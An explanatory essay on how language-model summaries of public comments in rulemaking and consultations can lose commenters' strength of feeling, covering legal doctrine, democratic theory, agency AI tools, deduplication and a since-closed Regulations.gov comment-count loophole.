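# AI summaries of public comments and the loss of preference intensity

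## What preference intensity is and how public comments carry it

An AI summary of public comments is a language model's short account of what many people have told a government, legislature or other body about a proposal. A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to read, label and write text. One proposal can draw tens of thousands of comments, so the people who decide on it may read the summary and few of the comments. They can usually learn from the summary which sides commenters took and what they argued, but it is harder to learn how much commenters cared, which is called preference intensity. A summary can lose this information even if it reports everyone's side correctly.

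### Where the comments come from

In the United States, federal agencies collect public comments through notice-and-comment rulemaking. The *Administrative Procedure Act* (National Archives) requires an agency to publish notice of a proposed rule and let interested people submit "written data, views, or arguments". The agency must then consider what is relevant and explain the basis and purpose of the final rule. Courts have interpreted this to mean that agencies must also answer significant comments. A docket is the public file of one rulemaking, including the proposal, the comments and the final rule. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collects 42.3 million comments sent to 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026, about 30.6 million of them to the Federal Communications Commission. At least seven federal agencies report using AI tools to help analyse comments.

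Other governments hold consultations, and legislatures invite submissions on bills. The British government runs around 500 consultations a year, according to *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, a page from its Incubator for Artificial Intelligence. The unit is testing Consult, a tool that sorts responses into themes, and plans a wider release in 2027. The IPU, the international organisation of parliaments, lists analysing public submissions as one use of AI for legislatures. Even a small country can receive a very large number of submissions. New Zealand's Treaty Principles Bill drew about 300,000, and the broadcaster RNZ (2025) reported that 90% of the written submissions opposed the bill, 8% supported it and 2% did not state a position.

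Deliberation platforms are software that collects opinions from many people, often by having them vote on one another's statements, and reports the result. The Consultation Guru blog post *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026) lists Polis, Remesh, Go Vocal and Cortico as examples and describes a newer one, Dembrane. Dembrane's users talk in small groups and record the conversation on their phones. The software transcribes the recordings and identifies themes, and participants can dispute the analysis before they leave the room, which people who send comments to an agency can seldom do.

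### What a language model does when it summarises

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting a likely next word, or piece of a word, and adding it to the text. To summarise comments, software gives the model the comments and an instruction, and the model produces a continuation that fits both. The model generates words such as "most", "some" and "concerns" in the same way, so they are not based on a count of commenters unless the surrounding software, or code that the model runs, has made one.

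Summarising a large collection of comments usually takes several steps. Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking*, an essay from the GPT-3.5 era, anticipated that agencies would use language models to cluster similar comments, classify them into fixed categories and summarise them. This process replaces each comment early on, first with a group, then with a label, then with a sentence about everyone who has that label. Each step can use only the information that the previous one kept. In Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem*, Beth Simone Noveck describes automated synthesis as compression that determines what an institution learns.

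### Stance, reasons, prevalence and intensity

Stance is the side a comment takes, usually support or oppose. Reasons are the grounds the writer gives, and preference intensity is how much the writer cares about the outcome. These three belong to individual comments, while prevalence, the number of people in the set who hold a view, belongs to the whole collection.

The number of people who comment, the reasons they give and the strength of their preferences can vary independently. Ten thousand people may share one reason, and a single engineer may supply a reason that nobody else thought of. *Two suggestions for handling a deluge of submissions*, an opinion piece from the New Zealand Initiative, a think tank, urges parliamentary committees to tabulate reasons instead of counting the people who submit them. A committee that did so would have a good list of arguments but would still not know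 how much the people making them cared about the outcome.

Political economists define intensity more exactly. In *Who cares?*, Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024) assign each person a number *u* between −1 and +1 for each proposed reform. A person is more likely to take action that takes time, effort or money, such as voting or donating, in support of the reform as *u* approaches +1, and against it as *u* approaches −1. The sign of *u* shows which side the person is on, and its absolute value, |*u*|, is the intensity of the preference. Nobody can observe *u* directly, so researchers estimate it from what people say and do.

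The definition combines how much someone likes or dislikes a proposal with how important the issue is to that person, which social psychologists measure separately. A retired lawyer may strongly dislike a change to fishing quotas but hardly think about it again, while a trawler owner may find it only somewhat bad but think about little else. Both measures affect *u*, as does anything else that makes a person act or give way. Intensity in this sense can also change with circumstances. Someone indifferent to a rule while it looks safe may care a great deal once an agency proposes to repeal it.

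The definition of preference intensity does not include tone. Suppose a shopkeeper writes four polite sentences saying that a proposed rule would close her shop by the spring, while another commenter calls the agency's staff idiots and gives no reason. The shopkeeper has more at stake and is probably more likely to attend a hearing. Anger may accompany intensity in many comments, but how closely the two go together is an empirical question that Cavaillé and colleagues did not test. When they invited people to write to their senators, they measured effort by the number of characters, not the wording.

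### Signals of intensity in a comment

The most direct signal of intensity is an explicit word or phrase such as "strongly", "deeply" or "above all", and such words do carry information. In October 2018, Cavaillé and colleagues surveyed 3,551 US citizens and let them pledge part of a possible lottery prize to an advocacy group. Those who strongly favoured or strongly opposed gun control pledged more to their own side than those who chose a milder answer. But people can also use strong words without feeling strongly. On issues that divide the parties, many people choose the strongest answer, some from conviction and some because it is what a loyal Democrat or Republican is supposed to think.

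The researchers gave a different, randomly chosen group 100 credits to spend on votes across ten issues. One vote on an issue used one credit, two used four and three used nine, so respondents could not vote heavily on every issue. These votes distinguished people who acted on their opinions from those who did not more accurately than the ordinary scale did. The advantage was clear for donations. In four later tasks the estimated effect was at least twice as large as with the ordinary scale, though smaller samples made those estimates less certain. On the ordinary scale, most women and men strongly supported equal pay for the sexes, but under the credit system, the more votes respondents cast on the issue, the larger the share who were women. Public comments resemble the ordinary scale in that a writer can put "strongly" in front of ten different points without giving up emphasis on any of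 them.

Personal stakes are often better evidence of intensity. A commenter who describes a sick child, a mortgage or a closing shop shows why the outcome matters to them. Such arguments are fairly rare. In the 558 dockets that Spangher and colleagues used to test language models, 5.8% of the claims in human comments were arguments from experience. They can also be false. Brookings warned that generative AI might be used to fake the personal stories that make a comment persuasive, although agency staff try to substantiate what people tell them. The absence of a personal story proves little, because many people with a lot to lose assume that a government office wants legal arguments and leave their own lives out.

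Detail suggests that the writer cared enough to read the proposal, but it also reflects training and money. Spangher and colleagues found technical content, such as citations of statutes or discussion of particular provisions, in 30% of all comments but only about 10% of those from individuals. A trade association with a legal department can produce twenty pages on an issue that is a low priority for its members.

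The same is largely true of effort, which readers tend to judge by length. A long letter can take an evening to write, while talk usually takes little effort. New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation relied partly on length in its 2025 consultation on a proposed Regulatory Standards Bill, which would write principles of good regulation into law. The ministry's *Summary of Submissions* (2025) explains that staff hand-read submissions that ran past 10,000 characters or came from an organisation, an iwi (Māori tribe) or a hapū (subtribe). These 939 submissions made up about 4% of the total and 34% of the text. Another 605 met the same test but reused text from someone else's submission. So roughly two in five of the submissions that were long or came from a group contained text borrowed from another submission. Language models make length an even weaker sign of effort, since they can turn one sentence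 of opinion into several pages in moments.

Intensity is harder to judge when a comment sets conditions. "I support this only if small shops are exempt" might come from a mild supporter with a suggestion, or from someone who will fight the rule to the end if the exemption fails. The written stance is "support" in both cases. A condition can also be a negotiating position or a courtesy before a refusal. Requests for change are common enough for this to matter. In the test dockets, 43.8% of the human claims asked the agency to modify the proposal, while 30.4% opposed it outright.

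Repeated submissions can come from one person or from many. Three submissions from one person suggest persistence, but an agency that removes duplicates also removes that evidence. New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation merged a person's emailed and online submissions into one, and also treated a submission with many signatures as one. In a mass comment campaign, organised supporters submit the same template with few or no changes. One template, which the ministry released on request (Ministry for Regulation, 2025), is three sentences long and includes the complaint that the bill "prioritizes big business over people and the environment".

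Sending a template takes a minute, so it reveals little about how much the sender cares. Someone with strong feelings may use one because they lack confidence in their own writing. RNZ (2025) reported that legislative staff count such forms, although the forms add no new ideas to the debate. The Ministry for Regulation also counted the template submissions it received, because they appeared to come from real members of the public. Its *Regulatory Standards Bill Initial findings from public consultation* (2025) reports that an initial look at email addresses found no evidence of bots. In the US rulemaking on net neutrality, by contrast, millions of comments bore the names of people who did not exist or had not sent them. A campaign can also use AI to word each copy differently, so that the copies look like thousands of separate efforts.

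### One hundred commenters

A small invented example shows how much intensity can matter. Each comment gets a score from −2 to +2. The descriptions of the scores come from a prompt in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) that asks a language model for five evenly spaced opinions. A writer at +2 is fully committed to the proposal, and one at +1 is in favour with reservations. A writer at 0 sees valid points on both sides. A writer at −1 is against the proposal but grants it some merit, and one at −2 is firmly against it.

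Of 100 people who comment on a rule, 60 mildly support it (+1) and 40 strongly oppose it (−2). The supporters contribute +60 and the opponents −80, so the total is −20 and the mean is −0.2, slightly against the rule.

Now suppose the summary reads, "Most support the rule, some have concerns." A reader who knows that "some" means 40 people will still picture mild objections, with 60 commenters at +1 and 40 at −1. The mean of those scores is +0.2, so the balance has reversed even though the reader has placed every commenter on the correct side. Misjudging the opponents by less than a full point is enough to cause this, because with 60 people at +1, the mean becomes positive once the 40 opponents are placed at anything milder than −1.5.

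The calculation assumes that different people's strengths of feeling are comparable. Averaging treats one person's −2 as twice the size of another person's +1. Cavaillé and colleagues raise this difficulty about their own method, since two respondents who each spend nine credits on an issue may not care about it equally. Survey answers have the same problem because "extremely important" does not mean the same thing to everyone. If the opponents in the example use strong words freely, and their −2 is worth only −1.4 on the supporters' scale, the true mean is just above zero and the reader's impression has the right sign.

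Part of the complaint holds even if feelings cannot be averaged or added up across people, and regardless of how much weight, if any, a decision-maker should give to intensity. Forty people said they were firmly against the rule, and the reader came away thinking they had reservations. The reader was mistaken about those 40 people's views.

### Three kinds of loss

The faulty summary included both views but weakened one, making it milder than its holders expressed it. A summary can also omit a view, or state it at full strength but misreport how many people hold it.

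| Summary | Loss | Supporters, as a reader pictures them | Opponents, as a reader pictures them | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the comments themselves) | None | 60 at +1 | 40 at −2 | −0.2 |
| "Commenters mildly support the rule." | Omission | 60 at +1 | None | +1.0 |
| "Most support the rule, some have concerns." | Weakening | 60 at +1 | 40 at −1 | +0.2 |
| "Nearly all mildly support the rule, a few strongly oppose it." | Wrong proportions | 90 at +1 | 10 at −2 | +0.7 |

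A single sentence in a summary can often obscure both how strongly people feel and how many of them feel that way. "Some have concerns" weakens the opposition, and "some" could mean five people, so a reader without the figures may get the number wrong.

Weakening moves the mean least in this table and is the hardest of the three to catch. An official can detect an omission by looking for the missing view and can correct proportions by counting. Neither check catches weakening, because both views are present and a count by stance still gives 60 to 40. Even a well-written summary can weaken a view, because the labels may already have removed differences in strength. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) had four language models record a stance, a main argument, a submitter type and a confidence rating for each comment on a US food-assistance rule, with no field for strength.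 The New Zealand ministry's model had four categories: support, partial support, oppose and unclear. It had two grades of support but only one category for opposition, which received 20,108 of the 22,821 submissions.

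## Whether strength of feeling should count in a decision

How much harm a summary does by muting strong feeling depends on whether that feeling should influence an official's decision. People have disagreed about this since long before language models existed.

### What US law requires

The Administrative Procedure Act invites "views", so a comment that only states a preference is proper, but the agency need not answer it. Judges require agencies to answer significant comments only, and they can strike down a rule as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency cannot explain how it got from the evidence to its choice. In *Rulemaking, Democracy, and Torrents of E-Mail* (2011), the law professor Nina Mendelson quotes the test for significance that the federal appeals court in Washington set out in *Home Box Office v. FCC* (1977). A comment is significant if it raises a point that, if true, is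 relevant to the decision and, if adopted, would require a change to the proposed rule. The commenter must also give some factual or policy basis, because the agency can ignore pure speculation. In 1996 a federal court vacated a rule of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) partly because the agency had not answered a commenter's factual claim about national water intake.

The shopkeeper who expects to close by spring has probably made a significant comment under this test, at least if she explains why, since the agency could respond by exempting small shops. Her despair does not add to the agency's duty, nor would a thousand more people repeating her point. In 1987 the same appeals court rejected the idea that in rulemaking "the majority of commenters prevail by sheer weight of numbers". Mendelson agrees with that ruling, although she wants agencies to take mass opinion more seriously.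 She knew of no case in which a court had overturned a rule because the agency ignored the values commenters expressed.

Some statutes leave even less room for feelings. The US Fish and Wildlife Service received about 670,000 comments on whether to list the polar bear as a threatened species, but the Endangered Species Act requires the agency to decide solely on scientific and commercial data. Many other statutes are broad enough to let officials consider what people value, but don't require them to.

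The courts' test also favours some kinds of argument over others. Holm and Goodwin (2025), in *Beyond Notice-and-Comment*, point out that judges generally require agencies to answer arguments based on technical expertise or on balancing competing interests, which companies and national organisations make well. People without technical training tend to explain themselves through stories about their own lives and communities. Agencies have little legal reason to study those stories closely, even though a reader would look there for evidence of what someone stands to lose.

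### An intense minority facing an indifferent majority

Under majority rule every vote counts equally, so 51 people with a slight preference defeat 49 who would suffer badly. Political theorists call this the intensity problem. The political scientist Robert Dahl examined it in *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956). *The "Intensity" Problem and Democratic Theory* (Kendall and Carey, 1968) quotes his observation that someone who accepts majority rule when both sides care equally might find it intolerable when a bare majority slightly prefers one policy and a bare minority very strongly prefers the other. Dahl added that "probably no one would advocate the Rule for every situation".

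Dahl nevertheless concluded that no constitutional or procedural rule can solve the problem, including judicial review and equal representation of the states in the Senate, according to Wikisum's *Dahl*, a set of graduate students' notes on the book. Equal seats in the Senate help people in small states, who may or may not be the ones who care most. Dahl put more trust in shared values and in the many points at which Americans can influence their government. Krouse (1982), in *Polyarchy & Participation*, quotes his judgment that there is a "high probability that any active and legitimate group will make itself heard" at some stage of a decision. Public comments are one stage where this might happen. Critics called this an elite theory of democracy, and it offers little to people who lack the time or organisation to be active.

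Kendall and Carey begin their reply with two couples deciding how to spend an evening. Three of the four have only mild preferences among bridge, a film, chamber music on the radio and conversation. The fourth, Mr Smith, is tired, has already listened to chamber music all afternoon and badly wants to sit and talk. Some theorists would let him have his way because it seems fairer and is less likely to cause a quarrel. Kendall and Carey reject the view that intense preferences should win just because they are intense, and they complain that Dahl offers no ethical ground for departing from majority rule, only the value of stability.

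Kendall and Carey worry that a majority that overrides people who care a great deal may lose their cooperation, so they think a well-built political system should let each side foresee how the other will react. They even give the American system an A+ for such foresight in the case of the Civil War, because Senator John C. Calhoun had warned in 1850 that the quarrel over slavery could end the Union. The example counts heavily against deferring to strong feeling as such, since the slaveholders Calhoun defended cared intensely about keeping other people enslaved. A majority can understand how strongly a minority feels and still be right to overrule it.

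### Intensity as evidence of who bears the harm

A more modest argument treats intensity as evidence that a decision would hurt someone. Carey (1972), in *Majority Rule Revisited*, imagines five shipwrecked men on a raft choosing whether to sail north or south. Majority rule is easy to defend there, because the five have the same information and will share the same fate. But most policies hurt some people far more than others, which Carey calls the law of differential impact. He takes up an old argument for democracy, that people can best tell where their own shoe pinches, and points out that majority rule gives no way of deciding who is hurt most. *Voting Squared*, a law review article, gives the example of a park that would greatly benefit a large minority of elderly people and families with young children. A bare majority can block it even if they only slightly prefer to save the money.

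On this view, an official who reads that 40 opponents feel strongly should find out why. The rule may impose a burden that the agency's economists have missed. If the burden turns out to be imaginary, the official can disregard how strongly they feel.

Mendelson starts with the questions that Congress leaves to agencies, such as how safe a drug must be, or whether the convenience of an infant bath seat justifies the risk of drowning. Technical expertise alone cannot settle these trade-offs. People who comment on a specific proposal tell the agency something about public values that it cannot learn from an election, because each voter casts a single vote for a candidate who stands for many policies.

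Agencies often disregard this information. When the National Park Service proposed to allow jet skis in two areas of Assateague Island National Seashore, 7,264 of the roughly 7,600 comments supported a complete ban, and about 170 supported the rule. The agency's final rule discussed safety, crowding and other technical issues but never engaged with the demand for a ban. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration did better in 1997 with a rule on switches for turning off car airbags. Almost all of the roughly 600 members of the public who commented thought that anyone who wanted a switch should have one. The agency believed that they were misjudging the risk, so it held focus groups to learn whether better information would ease their fears. It then kept the switches tightly restricted but added a public education campaign to address those fears.

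Mendelson would have agencies pay special attention to value-laden comments when they are particularly numerous, most of the docket takes the same view, the issue is relevant under the statute, the comments are coherent and persuasive, and they suggest a different direction from the one the agency had in mind. Such comments should prompt further work, such as a poll, a focus group or a discussion among senior officials. None of these five criteria measures how strongly anyone feels. A large campaign by people with mild preferences could meet them all, while 40 desperate shopkeepers would fail the first because they are too few. Mendelson considers intensity at the next step, suggesting focus groups partly to confirm how intense public views are.

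### Objections and replies

People who comment on a rule are not a random sample of those it affects. In a study of forty medium-sized US rulemakings that Mendelson cites, businesses sent more than 57% of the comments and public interest groups sent 6%. An official who averaged the strength of feeling in those dockets would mostly learn how strongly businesses felt. Mendelson replies that polls also have problems, including small samples and people who do not respond, and that mass campaigns partly offset the advantage of regulated companies. Her point about polls is weak, because an official can usually learn more about public opinion from a random sample of a thousand people than from a million volunteers. But evidence of harm does not require a representative sample. Forty credible accounts of shops that would have to close show that the rule would close some shops, even if nobody knows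 how many others would close or whether the people who stayed silent have as much to lose.

It is also hard to compare feelings between people, as the example of the hundred commenters showed. Dahl admitted he was puzzled about what judgments of intensity rest on, and Douglas Morgan of Northwestern University called his puzzlement "peculiar" in a reply to the book. Kendall and Carey doubted that polls asking people how much they agree measure intensity in a politically meaningful way. These doubts are a good reason not to add up scores and let the total decide, but they are a weaker objection to rough comparisons, which people make whenever they let someone like Mr Smith choose. Agencies cannot avoid such comparisons either. When they set a safety standard for bath seats, they weigh some parents' convenience against the danger to other people's children. Officials can often compare people's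 circumstances instead of their feelings, since losing a business is worse than losing a parking space for almost anyone.

If officials gave extra weight to strong feeling, commenters would learn to express more of it. Mendelson sees a similar danger in treating comments as a referendum, which would reward "astroturfing", or passing off an organised interest as a popular movement. One defence is to rely on signals that are hard to fake. Anyone can call a rule "devastating", but an official can check whether a commenter who fears losing a shop actually owns one. Exaggeration is therefore a bigger problem for tone than for personal stakes, although an agency with 50,000 comments will not have time to check many of them.

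Cynthia Farina, Mary Newhart and Josiah Heidt (2013) argue that rulemaking, unlike an election, owes its legitimacy to open and reasoned deliberation. In their view, the preferences in mass comments may be good enough for choosing a government but not for making a rule, even one that depends heavily on values. Mendelson thinks agencies will decide the value questions anyway, and will be tempted to hide them in technical language if they do not answer comments about values.

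Farina's objection does not apply to much of what commenters feel strongly about. "This will close my shop" is a reason, and it is a stronger one the more the writer stands to lose. "I hate this" is usually not a reason, but it can be when the purpose of a rule depends on what people want. For example, the Agriculture Department barred irradiated food from carrying the "organic" label solely because of consumer preference, and cited the overwhelming view of commenters as its evidence.

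Strong objections also tend to arrive late. An agency that changes a proposal too much after receiving comments may have to publish it again and invite more, so it has reason to settle the main questions before anyone comments. When the comments arrive, officials can more easily adjust a number than reconsider the plan. James Goodwin, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards a People-centered Regulatory Democracy* (2026), proposes that agencies plan public participation in sequence, because different stages call for democratic or technical expertise. An agency could then ask what people care about while it still has several options.

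### What the EPA did with mass comment campaigns

*Lost in the flood?* (Balla, Beck and colleagues, 2022) examined 1,049 mass comment campaigns in 22 EPA rulemakings between 2012 and 2017. When they presented an earlier version, the researchers explained that they had coded the content of the campaigns, other comments, and the proposed and final rules. This let them check whether the agency mentioned a campaign in its written responses and whether the final rule contained the changes the campaign had requested. The EPA mentioned campaigns, but at lower rates than other comments. Its final rules generally did not match the changes that commenters wanted, especially those requested by campaigns.

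Even so, the EPA responded to the vast majority of campaigns between 2012 and 2016, according to the working paper that preceded the article, *Lost in the Flood?* (2019).

Balla and colleagues think that legal requirements explain the pattern better than politics does, because campaigns generally contain little of the "relevant matter" that an agency must consider. That fits the *Home Box Office* test. The pattern does not show that the EPA disregarded strength of feeling, since the size of a campaign is a poor measure of it and an agency can read a request carefully and still have legal grounds to refuse. *Policy Influence*, a study by the political scientist Devin Judge-Lord, examines whether campaigns also affect agencies indirectly, through the elected officials who oversee them.

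If the EPA's record is typical, a summary that conveyed intensity accurately might change few federal rules. It could matter more to legislators, who answer to voters and do not have to justify each decision to a court. Agencies also sometimes find public opinion useful. In March 2015 the head of the EPA told a Senate committee that 87.1% of the comments counted so far supported the agency's proposed water rule, according to *EPA's Shocking Actions to Gain Support for Its Water Rule* by Daren Bakst (2015), a critic of the proposal. Senators could not tell from that figure whether the supporters cared as much as the opponents.

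### Effort as a signal when drafting is cheap

Effort is a rough check on exaggeration, because someone who barely cares is unlikely to spend an evening on a letter. The internet weakened this check well before language models did. Brookings' *More than spam?* describes how a commenter once had to track down a paper copy of the Federal Register, where agencies publish their proposals, and mail a letter. Now one click is enough. Writing an original, well-argued comment still took work, but language models have made that easier too.

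In *Whose voice counts?*, Arsenault and Kreps (2026) ran a survey experiment in which participants wrote mock comments on a policy proposal, some with a language model's help and some without. Participants at all levels of education said the model made writing easier, but it did not improve their own ratings of how well they understood the policy. Reviewers gave higher ratings to the comments written with help, again regardless of the writer's education. Arsenault and Kreps suggest this could help less-educated people write comments that policymakers take seriously. It also means a polished comment is weaker evidence that its author worked hard on it or knows the subject well.

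A simple model shows how making comments easier to write affects what an official can infer from them. Here |*u*| is the intensity of a person's preference, from 0 to 1. Suppose that people comment only if |*u*| is greater than the effort of writing, measured on the same scale, and that intensities are spread evenly across the population. If the effort is 0.6, 40% of people comment and their average intensity is 0.8. If a language model reduces the effort to 0.1, 90% comment and the average falls to 0.55. The official receives more than twice as many comments, but each is weaker evidence that its author cares.

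Commenting was never equally difficult for everyone, however. Suppose the difficulty used to be 0.1 for a lobbyist and 0.9 for a nurse who works nights. A nurse with an intensity of 0.8 would have stayed silent while a lobbyist with an intensity of 0.2 wrote in, and an official who judged by effort would have concluded that the lobbyist cared more. If the difficulty falls to 0.1 for both, both comment. Whether easier drafting leaves officials better or worse informed therefore depends on how much of the old difference in effort came from caring and how much from skill and free time. Arsenault and Kreps did not set out to answer this. They asked people to write, so we cannot tell from their experiment who would have commented unprompted, and the reviewers rated quality, not how much the writers cared.

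### Discounting intensity knowingly

Farina and her co-authors would give mass preferences much less weight than Mendelson would, but neither side wants to treat comments as votes. Mendelson (2012) writes in *Should Mass Comments Count?* that "all agree" on this. Her 2011 article also offers agencies the alternative of announcing that they will give such preferences no weight. Officials need to know about strong feeling either to weigh it or to explain to the people concerned why it did not change the decision.

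Someone who thinks that feelings should have no influence might prefer a summary without them, much as a judge keeps inflammatory evidence from a jury. An agency could defend that choice if it made it deliberately and told the public. But a summary that turns firm opposition into "some concerns" gives the official no sign that anything is missing, so the official can't knowingly discount how strongly people feel. *All Public Voices Are Equal, But Are Some More Equal Than Others* (Kim, 2026) describes agencies' growing use of language models to process comments, and the risk grows with that use.

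## How agencies turn submissions into a list of arguments

In the summer of 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, offered a program called SweetREX to the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). SweetREX uses a language model to recommend which regulations to delete, draft the paperwork and process the public comments that follow. The advocacy group Democracy Forward obtained the slides and instructions under the Freedom of Information Act and shared them with the news site FedScoop, which published *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*.

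The documents, headed *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool*, describe a process that HUD's lawyers could complete without opening a comment. After a comment period closes, the legal team requests an analysis of the comments from a range of dates. The software groups comments that make the same argument and summarises each group. The lawyers combine any groups they think belong together, and the software writes new summaries. The lawyers then select the arguments for the final rule, and the software emails them a draft of it within a few minutes.

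DOGE proposed this process, but HUD may never have adopted it. The department did not answer FedScoop's questions about the tool and does not list it in its inventory of AI systems. But agencies have long followed the same steps. They collect comments, remove copies, split letters into points, group the points and choose which to answer. A comment can lose some of its strength at each step, before anyone writes a summary.

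### Tools in use, pilots and plans

Federal agencies have used AI to analyse comments for years, according to Cary Coglianese, a professor of regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, cited in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026). More than 200 agencies use the website Regulations.gov. In *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, Marcum and Paine (2026) calculated that the number of rulemaking comments published there rose from about 46,000 a year in 2000–2007 to 1.52 million a year in 2016–2025. A few very large dockets drove the increase.

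The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses a generative AI tool to judge whether each commenter supports a proposed rule, opposes it or is neutral. The Department of Transportation's AI plans describe a tool that categorises comments and detects their sentiment, or emotional tone. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), an extract from a Bloomberg article on the Society of Environmental Journalists' website, mentions both tools. The CDC's parent department, Health and Human Services, explains in *Using Generative AI for Stance Analysis of Public Comments* that the CDC tool uses a generative model because a classifier trained on comments about one rule may fail on the next, where people make different arguments.

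Another part of HHS went further with a proposed rule on Head Start, the federal early education programme for children from poor families. HHS's *Analyzing Public Comments on Proposed Rule* describes how a language model labelled segments of comments and drafted summaries by topic, which specialists from the Office of Head Start then refined. HHS retired the system in February 2024.

The EPA's AI tools for handling comments are mostly still pilots or plans. Its 2025 inventory includes a trial in its Region 8 office of a model that summarises comments and drafts responses, according to National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA’s Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026). In October 2025 the EPA told commenters that humans draft its responses. Both can be true if Region 8 staff use the model's text only as a starting point for their own drafts, but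 they may then read the model's summary of a comment before the comment itself.

The Department of Energy's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory built a tool called CommentNEPA for environmental reviews. Route Fifty's *How a national lab is using data and AI* (2025) reported that users in several agencies were testing it, and Department of Energy slides mention more than ten real cases.

| Body | What the software does | Status |
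|---|---|---|
| CDC | Labels each comment as support, oppose or neutral | In use by August 2026 |
| Department of Transportation | Categorises comments and detects sentiment | In use, according to its AI plans |
| Pacific Northwest National Laboratory | Splits letters, extracts concerns and sorts them | In testing with several agencies in August 2025 |
| EPA, Region 8 | Summarises comments and drafts responses | Pilot |
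| HHS, Office of Head Start | Labelled segments and drafted summaries | Retired in February 2024 |
| CDC | Groups similar comments for staff to read | In development when HHS listed it |
| EPA | Picks out "substantive material" | Not yet deployed in the 2025 inventory |
| HHS, Medicare and Medicaid agency | Analyses comments through a contractor | Under consideration when HHS listed it |
| HUD | Groups comments by argument and drafts the final rule | Proposed by DOGE, use unknown |

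The Medicare and Medicaid agency hoped to cut the time and resources for reviewing comments on two annual insurance documents by 25%, according to HHS's *Review Regulatory Comments*.

Outsiders often learn little about how agencies process comments in practice. In April 2026, the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that recommends improvements to agency procedure, sought consultants for a project on the subject (*ACUS Update*, Yale Journal on Regulation, 2026). In October, the Conference asked the public for information on how agencies process comments.

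### Collecting submissions and reading attachments

People send agencies web forms, emails, letters and recordings, and some speak at public meetings. Staff turn all of these into numbered documents, each with its author and date if known. *Testing Artificial Intelligence Tools to Streamline the Public Comment-Review Process* (Parker, Miracle and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the start of an environmental review, before anyone considers the arguments in them.

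Some evidence of how strongly commenters feel never reaches the file. The EPA rejects comments that contain profanity or threats, and does not notify the sender. The rule against profanity can exclude good evidence of intensity, such as a farmer's angry account of what he stands to lose. The agency accepts audio and video only with a written comment, which becomes the official one, so a resident who tearfully describes a flood on video must also describe it in writing. It generally ignores material that a commenter only links to.

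Attachments are a more technical problem. A person can type "see attached" into the web form and put twenty pages of reasoning in a PDF, and software that reads only the form will find two words. When Najera and colleagues collected 1,260 comments on the food-assistance rule, the official download interface gave them no links to the attachments. They obtained the files only after an AI coding assistant helped them work out the pattern of the web addresses. An agency has better access to its own files, but its software still has to open them and read scans, tables and footnotes. If it can't, it will miss the most from long, detailed comments, including those from people who cared enough to write a report.

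Even a model that opens the file may read the wrong part of it. Parker and colleagues gave one letter to every model they had available, and all returned email headers, contact details and the signature block instead of the letter's content. The researchers suspected that this surrounding text had interfered with the software that retrieves passages for the model. The models were GPT-4 Turbo and others from the same period or earlier, so the failure is a poor guide to how often current models would make the same mistake.

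### Removing duplicates

Most of the comments in a large docket may be copies. In 2023, the EPA received about 122,200 comments on its proposed drinking water limits for PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals. About 120,500 of them were mass mailings, according to the consultancy Cadmus, which leaves roughly 1,700 others.

For a mass campaign, the EPA posts one representative letter along with the number it received. If handwritten letters arrive in a bundle, however, it scans and posts all of them. A sample and a count are enough to record identical letters, but they can omit what people changed or added in letters that are nearly identical.

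Software finds near-duplicates by measuring how much text two letters share. One common method breaks each letter into overlapping runs of three words. It then divides the number of distinct runs that appear in both letters by the number that appear in at least one of them. Identical letters score 1, and letters with no run in common score 0.

Suppose a campaign's template reads, "Please withdraw this rule. It puts profit ahead of clean water and public health." Its 14 words form 12 three-word runs, beginning with "please withdraw this" and "withdraw this rule". One supporter adds at the end, "Our well already made my daughter sick." Her letter has 21 words and 19 runs, including all 12 from the template, so the score is 12/19, or 0.63. If the software treats anything above 0.95 as a copy, it keeps her letter as a separate comment.

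If no run repeats, a template of *n* words with *k* words added at the end scores (*n* − 2)/(*n* − 2 + *k*). With a 200-word template, the same seven words give 198/205, or 0.97, and the software counts the letter as a copy. An official will see the sample letter and a total that includes this woman, but won't learn that her daughter is ill. A letter with up to ten words added to this template would still count as a copy. The longer the template, the more a supporter has to add before the software treats the letter as different.

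Comparing individual sentences avoids this problem but can separate a sentence from its context. For *Argument Identification in Public Comments from eRulemaking* (2019), researchers removed sentences that were more than 95% similar to one another, leaving about 1.8 million sentences from 2,095 dockets. This method would keep the sentence about the well however long the template was, but would detach it from the request to withdraw the rule. On its own, the sentence could have come from someone who wants a stricter rule. The researchers needed unique sentences more than whole letters because they were building a dataset to study types of argument. An agency could keep both by removing the template's text from each copy and linking what remains to the full letter.

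The EPA applies its posting rule to "duplicate or near duplicate copies". Its guidance for commenters does not define how similar comments must be to count as near duplicates, and it does not mention added sentences. Someone who personalises a form letter therefore can't tell whether the official making the decision will see what they added.

### How the Regulations.gov count went wrong

Once an agency replaces thousands of letters with one sample, the count is the only record of how many people wrote. Until September 2026 anyone could inflate the total on Regulations.gov. The comment form asked people who attached a file whether it contained comments from more than one person or organisation. Those who answered yes could enter any number up to 999,999, and the site added that number to its total of comments received.

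In *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg*, Haddad and Marcum (2026) describe testing the comment count on a Bureau of Land Management docket in July. The docket showed 310 comments when they submitted one comment with an attachment and entered 999,999 as the number of comments it represented. The next day the site showed more than a million.

Haddad and Marcum were investigating a proposal by the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to change the rules for federal grants. When comments closed on 13 July, Regulations.gov showed 496,769, according to McKenzie (2026), a reporter for the American Institute of Physics. Other news outlets published similar figures. Haddad and Marcum guessed that the true number was close to the 50,000 or so comments that OMB had posted by then. They were right that the count was inflated, but their guess was far too low. Marcum and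 Haddad (2026) reported in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* that by October OMB had posted 164,654 comments, while the site still showed 496,606 received.

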